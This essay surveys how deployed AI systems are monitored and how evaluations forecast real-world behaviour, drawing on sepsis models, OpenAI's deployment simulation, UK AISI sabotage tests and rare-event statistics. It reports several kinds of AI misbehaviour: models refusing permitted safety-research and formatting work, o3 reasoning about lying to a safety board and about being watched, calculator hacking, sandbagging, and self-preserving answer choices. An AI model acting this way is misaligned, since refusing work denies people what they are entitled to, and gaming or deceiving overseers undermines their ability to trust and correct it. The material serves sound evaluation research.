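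Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic's developers labelled the onset of sepsis. They counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, so they had trained the model to predict what clinicians already recognised. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up on 77,000 patients. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after a patient had been tested or treated for sepsis, which came too late to be of much use. Scores elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

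A CUSUM chart would probably not have exposed this problem, because such charts detect departures from a baseline, and this model's baseline predictions at Michigan were already poor. A hospital has to check a model's starting performance against independent labels before it can usefully monitor for changes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version scored higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

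False alarms remain common because sepsis is uncommon. When each health system set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. Yet the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was only moderately higher at MetroHealth, at 20% against 13%, because sepsis was less than half as common there. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts.

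The alerts may also have influenced which patients were labelled as having sepsis. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. They did not test whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

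### Estimating risk continually

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to get around the shortage of labels by combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Suppose an AI grader finds errors in 4% of 10,000 chatbot replies. On a separate random sample of 200, people find errors in 7% and the grader in 4.5%. The grader therefore underestimates the error rate by about 2.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 6.5%. If people and the grader disagree on only seven of the 200 replies, the standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the human labels alone. Machine labels would add little if the grader often disagreed with people, so the method adjusts how much it relies on them during monitoring.

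The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error rate since release exceeds the rate before release by more than a set tolerance. Even if the team checks the results every day, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however bad the grader is. CUSUM lacks this guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. In experiments with image classification, language models and telecommunications, the new method was faster and more accurate than existing ones.

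But the guarantee applies to the average since release, so a long good record can mask a recent decline. If the triage tool had a 5% error rate for 100 days and a 7% rate after that, the average would take another 100 days to reach 6%. With a tolerance of one point, the monitor should not raise an alarm before then. A team worried about late changes would have to restart the average periodically or run a CUSUM chart alongside it.

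In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that is also meant to find the source of a risk and respond to it. CENTRY observes only a system's inputs and actions. It repeats four stages, called surprise, explain, learn and predict. It predicts each interaction in advance, then measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. An event with a predicted probability of 0.2 has a surprise of about 1.6, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. CENTRY then estimates whether the cause is a passing fluctuation or a lasting change in the system's data, hardware or model, and updates its predictions.

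Each of the three components has a *risk budget*, the largest expected harm that the operator will accept from it. A hospital might allow the triage tool 10 units in total, with 3 for data, 2 for hardware and 5 for the model. If the estimated harm from data rose to 4, CENTRY could restrict the use of a suspect dataset while leaving the model alone. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under demanding conditions, the system will stay within its budgets with high probability. For example, the estimated chances of a breach must be accurate, and an intervention that works must be available.

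CENTRY can learn which behaviour points to which cause by training on a database of past cases with evidence from experiments, audits or incident investigations. Its own explanations enter the database only after later evidence supports them, which keeps it from training on unconfirmed ones. This precaution is sensible, but it means somebody still has to investigate incidents, and good labels remain scarce. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that the split into data, hardware and model is a working approximation, and that the effects of users or other AI systems would need their own components.

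Another difficulty is that surprise doesn't reliably indicate harm. A harmless change in how people phrase their questions could be very surprising, while a monitor trained on GPT-4o's recent conversations might have predicted the model's harmful flattery quite well by late April 2025.

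## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Even good monitoring detects a failure only after some users have encountered it. Developers would rather know before release how often a new model will flatter, lie or help with something dangerous, but researchers disagree about whether tests can predict this.

Some hold that sufficiently realistic tests support claims about real use. The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, which now replays real conversations using unreleased models, forecasts how often each model will misbehave, and tries to check the forecasts after release. Others hold that behaviour depends on the whole decision system and the people who use it, so a score for the model alone is weak evidence of how a product built around it will behave. They add that models often detect tests and may behave differently in them.

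### One model in two products

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary medical products built on the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first product passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask for any missing information about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

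A test of the bare model would give the same score to two products built on it, even if they behave differently in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues write behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the *scaffolding* around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. Nobody can work out B from M alone unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

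Two trained coders rated 16 well-known benchmarks on eight properties of a conversation, such as whether the model clarifies vague requests. None scored whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. Benchmarks built from real conversations also had gaps. Chatbot Arena, which collects people's preferences between models' replies, covered four of the eight properties at least partly. Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scores them differently, covered one.

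A further experiment used 180 transcripts to test three models in four scaffolds, with 15 transcripts for each combination. One scaffold told the model to help users verify its answers. This raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The samples were small, but the change in Claude's score is too large to be a fluke. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

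One objection is that companies already measure their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks and return visits show whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. The GPT-4o update, for example, looked successful partly because users returned daily. Another objection is that only tests of the bare model allow fair comparisons between companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing every model in the same few scaffolds. These tests would keep the comparison fair but cover only those scaffolds.

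I think their argument is right about the bare model, but it leaves a lot of room for testing.

A developer can test the assembled product under realistic conditions, which holds S and C roughly fixed. The argument also doesn't establish how much behaviour varies between real products. If it varied little, a model's score would be a useful guide, though not proof.

The gap is probably widest for agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. For example, the model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then answer whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to piece the same facts together from a mix of emails, lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would also choose its own actions instead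 of picking from a list, see the results of each step, and plan using memory and tools.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They also cite a study in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary. It also comes largely from tests of agents, so it shows that chat tests can fail to predict behaviour in more realistic agent tests, but not how well those agent tests predict behaviour in real use.

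### Models that recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two ways. They show a model a transcript and ask if it came from a test, to see whether the model can recognise one. They also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, to see whether it recognises them unprompted.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks such remarks through the training of its o3 model. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. The model also reasoned more about how someone might score or oversee its work, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. In one scenario, the model had to send a safety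 board a copy of answers it had given privately. It reasoned that the board could not check the answers and that it could lie, then raised the concern that a hidden evaluation would compare the copy with the originals.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it guesses wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI found that this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved, but more metagaming did not always mean better behaviour.

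When a model mentions tests or oversight less often, the change is hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, such remarks, known as metagaming, fell from 54.9% of samples late in one training stage to 2.7% at release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The same doubt applies to a later result. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

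### How deployment simulation works

*Deployment simulation* means replaying real past conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave in use. It responds to both objections, because the conversations come from real users and contain few of the signs that give tests away. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure in five steps:

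1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each known kind of misconduct, and count how many replies it flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
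5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Suppose graders flag 20 of 200,000 replayed replies for a certain fault, which gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 15 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, as it would be if the rate were 6.7. Williams and colleagues measure errors as ratios because a developer cares more about whether a harm will triple than about a difference of a few cases per 100,000.

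Their study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's results. For the earlier models, the team made its forecasts after the fact.

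They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The second was a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Across the three changes of model, the real rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because neither the old model nor the new one produced any extremist content on those prompts. Without these three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.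 Simulation looks better in all three comparisons, but the samples are small and its advantage is smaller in the last two.

For GPT-5.4, simulation scored slightly worse on average than the forecast that nothing would change, although it came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct. The score measured how surprising the real counts were given each forecast. The table gives five of the rates, per 100,000 replies.

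| Misconduct | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The first three rows largely determined the average. Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no forecast based on the old rate could have done. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became somewhat more common. Its error on emotional reliance affected the score less but is worrying, because that category is closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

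Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates really changed, compared with 3 of the other 9. Part of this advantage comes from how the categories were grouped, because a forecast of no change must do badly on categories selected because they changed. A developer can't know before release which categories will change. Still, a forecast of no change can never warn of a change, so simulation can be useful even if its average error is no lower.

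OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

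The study by Williams and colleagues gives only weak evidence about forecasts made entirely before release. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These forecasts did slightly worse on average than assuming no change, and their advantage over Challenging Prompts could have been chance. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing against, and the corrections weakened its case. To its credit, the team published all three versions. The numbers above are the corrected ones.

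### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved *calculator hacking*, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but acts as if it had searched for information. The answer may be right, but the model has misled the user about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means exploiting how training scores a model's work instead of doing what the developers wanted.

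Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models, and their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. This is encouraging for the third step of the procedure, although they ran the search after release and the behaviour was fairly common. Their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was far too low. They forecast 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

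To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate, so any difference must come from the simulated conditions or from chance. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing it with this replay shows how much that choice affected the forecast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 4 per 100,000, the model's replay of its own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. The forecast is too low by a factor of 5, which combines a factor of 1.25 from the older conversations and a factor of 4 from the unrealistic conditions. The two errors can also offset each other. If the forecast had been 15, it would have looked quite accurate, even though the older conversations had raised it by a factor of 3 and the unrealistic conditions had lowered it by a factor of 4.

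For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulated conditions. If the conditions had been simulated perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

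Developers can also run a check before release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error of this check was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce harmful content about as often as GPT-5.5, except that rule-breaking sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. Unchecked forecasts are only more test scores, so a developer that keeps improving its simulation should keep a copy of the version that made them so that it can check them later.

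For the typical kind of misconduct, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during those weeks. The variation supports Vishwarupe and colleagues' point that the model is only one cause of what users see.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues also gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help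 with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's own reasoning followed the same pattern. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

These results are strong evidence that replay removes the clues that reveal ordinary tests, but a model might still be able to tell the difference. GPT-5.2 judged transcripts one at a time, and it might have done better if it had compared a real conversation directly with a simulated one. The simulated transcripts also came from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. Before a real release, the new model would continue a conversation that an older model had begun, and it might notice the change in style.

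### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's task is harder than replaying a chat, which requires little more than its text. The agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the files may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

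OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, this simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. If the agent repeats a call from the original task, the simulator can return the original result. If the agent tries to run a program that needs no outside connection, the simulator can run it on the copied code and report what happened.

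The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. A separate model was shown the real and simulated continuations of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones.

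The second check matters more, because a simulation can look convincing and still give the wrong rates. In the first check, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might spot more. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but not the rates that followed, so the evidence for agents is weaker than for chat. OpenAI has kept using the method, and in September 2026 it reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

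### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also built tests from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. A developer can't estimate this by replaying ordinary conversations, because very few of them give the model a chance to sabotage such research.

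The researchers built a test environment that imitates Anthropic's Claude Code, with another model playing the user and the tools. To check its realism, they summarised tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code and reran them there. They then showed models a real transcript beside one from the test environment and asked which was the test. The best model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than guessing. Scores below chance may be noise, or the models may have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

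The models were much better at recognising a test when the transcript involved an opportunity for sabotage. Their stated reason was often that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns an implausible result, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce awareness from the environment but will have little effect on awareness from the task.

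They argue that a test can still be a fair guide to real use when the task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested, as long as the same task would make it equally suspicious in real use. If real use gives the model better evidence that nobody is watching, it could behave differently there.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to format some text for the researchers because the text described their test scenarios, and it objected to a second task until a researcher wrote an explanation of why the work mattered. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show a tendency seen in tests also appearing in use.

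Finding no sabotage is harder to interpret. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and these models could recognise the relevant scenarios. OpenAI can compare its forecasts with millions of later conversations. The institute has no comparable record of real opportunities for sabotage, so researchers have the least chance to check their tests of the most damaging behaviour.

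### What replay cannot show

Deployment simulation tests a new model on what people asked an old one. If people start using the new model for a new purpose, as ChatGPT's users did with personal advice, past conversations will not include it. Using the most recent conversations should help with gradual changes, but not with a use that begins because the new model can do something the old one could not.

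The sample also leaves out some current uses, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects where bad advice would hurt them most. Replay also misses most failures too rare to appear in the sample. Outsiders without a company's records have to rely on public conversations.

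New tools and abilities cause a similar problem. If a model can send payments for the first time, earlier conversations don't show how it will use that ability. Greater persistence can also cause this problem, even when the tools stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed.

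Users also adapt to a model. OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, using several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which suggests that this limitation matters little for most of the 20 kinds of misconduct. It could matter much more for flattery, because a single regenerated reply can't reproduce the feedback loop between users' ratings and training.

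Finally, the graders can miss misconduct. To detect deception, they often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out or disguise its intentions. The comparison after release doesn't solve this because it uses the same graders. If they miss nine out of ten lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is ten times the forecast. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI admitted that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it," according to the news site Transformer.

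## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A developer who replays a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. If people then use the system 100 million times a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent after release because of this difference in scale alone. A developer can't estimate the rate of such a failure in advance just by counting the tests that passed.

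### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

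If a system passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

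Safety evaluations often use too few runs to rule out rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of language models often aren't. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and rewords each one 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 100 times weaker than 100,000 independent tests would give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who merely doubts independence eventually becomes less confident in a driverless car's reliability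 as it drives more miles without a failure, because the clean run could also mean that outcomes tend to repeat. A record with some isolated failures can support more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because it shows that outcomes vary.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which estimates how many miles of test-driving would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

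This is the most favourable case because it assumes no deaths. If deaths occur, the developer has to estimate their rate, which takes far more miles. The table gives the miles needed for three goals, all at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
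| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer must observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Showing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles, because smaller improvements are harder to detect.

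Kalra and Paddock rely on assumptions that mostly make the task look easier than it is. They treat the human death rate as fixed and known exactly, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also use one average for all roads and motor vehicles, including motorcycles. A company that tested only on quiet suburban streets in good weather would need a different benchmark.

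Test-driving can demonstrate a good injury record in a few million miles. For deaths, the main obstacle is the size of the fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but a fleet that large would mean widespread use, and whether to allow that before the evidence exists is a separate dispute.

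### What a change to the software does to the count

No company would leave its driving software unchanged for 12.5 years. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, gives a German example in which cars must drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to support a claimed average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. Burton adds that every change to the driving function or its environment would mean starting again. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* concludes that developers will never finish driving the required distance, because new versions will arrive long before they do.

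The rule of three assumes that the failure probability p stays the same throughout. An update can fix one fault and introduce another, so miles driven before it may not show how often the updated system fails. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes reuse earlier evidence by showing that a change leaves most of the program untouched. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says this is probably infeasible for machine-learned parts, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

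*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a method for working out how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep when the conditions change but the software does not. In its example, a car has driven through winter in one city and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then finds the least favourable result across all sets of prior beliefs that fit these statements.

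After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, as would about 120 more clean summer ones. The old winter evidence is therefore worth roughly an eighth as much as new summer evidence here, and adding more of it helps less and less. No number of winter scenarios can remove the doubt about whether summer is really no worse.

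Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave cases where software and conditions change together to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews related methods that carry evidence over to a changed system. One method assumes that the change is an improvement, which is often uncertain for a language model. OpenAI had reason to think that each change in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was beneficial, but the combined changes made the model worse than the version it replaced.

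### Making rare failures common on purpose

Testers can also spend more of their time on dangerous conditions. Michigan Engineering's *Advancing road-readiness testing of self-driving cars* (2017) describes a method based on data from more than 25 million miles of real driving. Its developers say it can evaluate a car's handling of dangerous situations 300 to 100,000 times faster. But a car that fails often in a test full of dangerous situations may still fail very rarely on real roads, so the tester has to convert the failure rate in the test into a rate for real driving.

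*Importance sampling* weights each test result by the probability of that case in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the system fails in 1% of those dangerous cases and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary tests have only about a 1% chance of showing any failure.

Now the tester draws half of the 10,000 tests from the dangerous condition. About 50 of those 5,000 fail. The condition makes up 1/10,000 of real cases but half of the test, so each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted failures add up to 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives one in a million, the true rate. With 50 failures, the estimate would typically be off by about 14% from chance alone. An ordinary test would need about 50 million cases to be as precise.

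A directed search, like the one that found near-collisions in aircraft software, makes failures common in tests, but testers can't use it alone to estimate how often they will happen. Importance sampling can provide that estimate if the tester knows how common the dangerous condition is. If the tester assumes the condition occurs once in 10,000 cases but it really occurs once in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low.

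The tester also has to know which condition to sample. Suppose nobody has thought of a second condition that is just as rare and dangerous. The 5,000 ordinary tests would have only about a 39% chance of including it, and would almost certainly show no failure from it. The estimate would stay at one in a million when the true rate was two in a million, and the tester could not detect the error from the results.

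### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model assigns a probability to every reply it might write, so a tester can measure how likely a prompt was to cause a failure even when the actual reply was harmless. A clean driving record doesn't provide this information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a large deployment are to cause a failure, based on a small test in which nothing went wrong.

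They call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher. If the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line, then

- log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative.

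The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is the one for which S = 1/n. Solving for it gives the forecast for a deployment of n prompts:

- ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a
- p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. The line through these points has a slope of about −4.6 and an intercept of about −16.1. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the top score by 0.5.

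| Number of prompts, n | Score that one prompt in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 0.066 |

The worst prompt in the test would produce the behaviour about once in 1,600 tries, so the developer would probably never have seen it. The worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce it about once in 15 tries.

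The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many measurements tends to follow one of three families of curve, much as their average tends to follow a bell curve. One family, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that looks straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues use it mainly because it fitted the data, though they also argue for it informally by analogy with how language models improve during training.

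The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this is quick to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast behavior in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the versions of those models from before safety training.

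The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. On average, though, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

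In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average forecast error was only a factor of about 1.5. The researchers forecast about as accurately how often a model with a given system prompt would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer, but the questions were multiple-choice, and the answers may be weak evidence of how an agent would act.

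Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. A developer who tested only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

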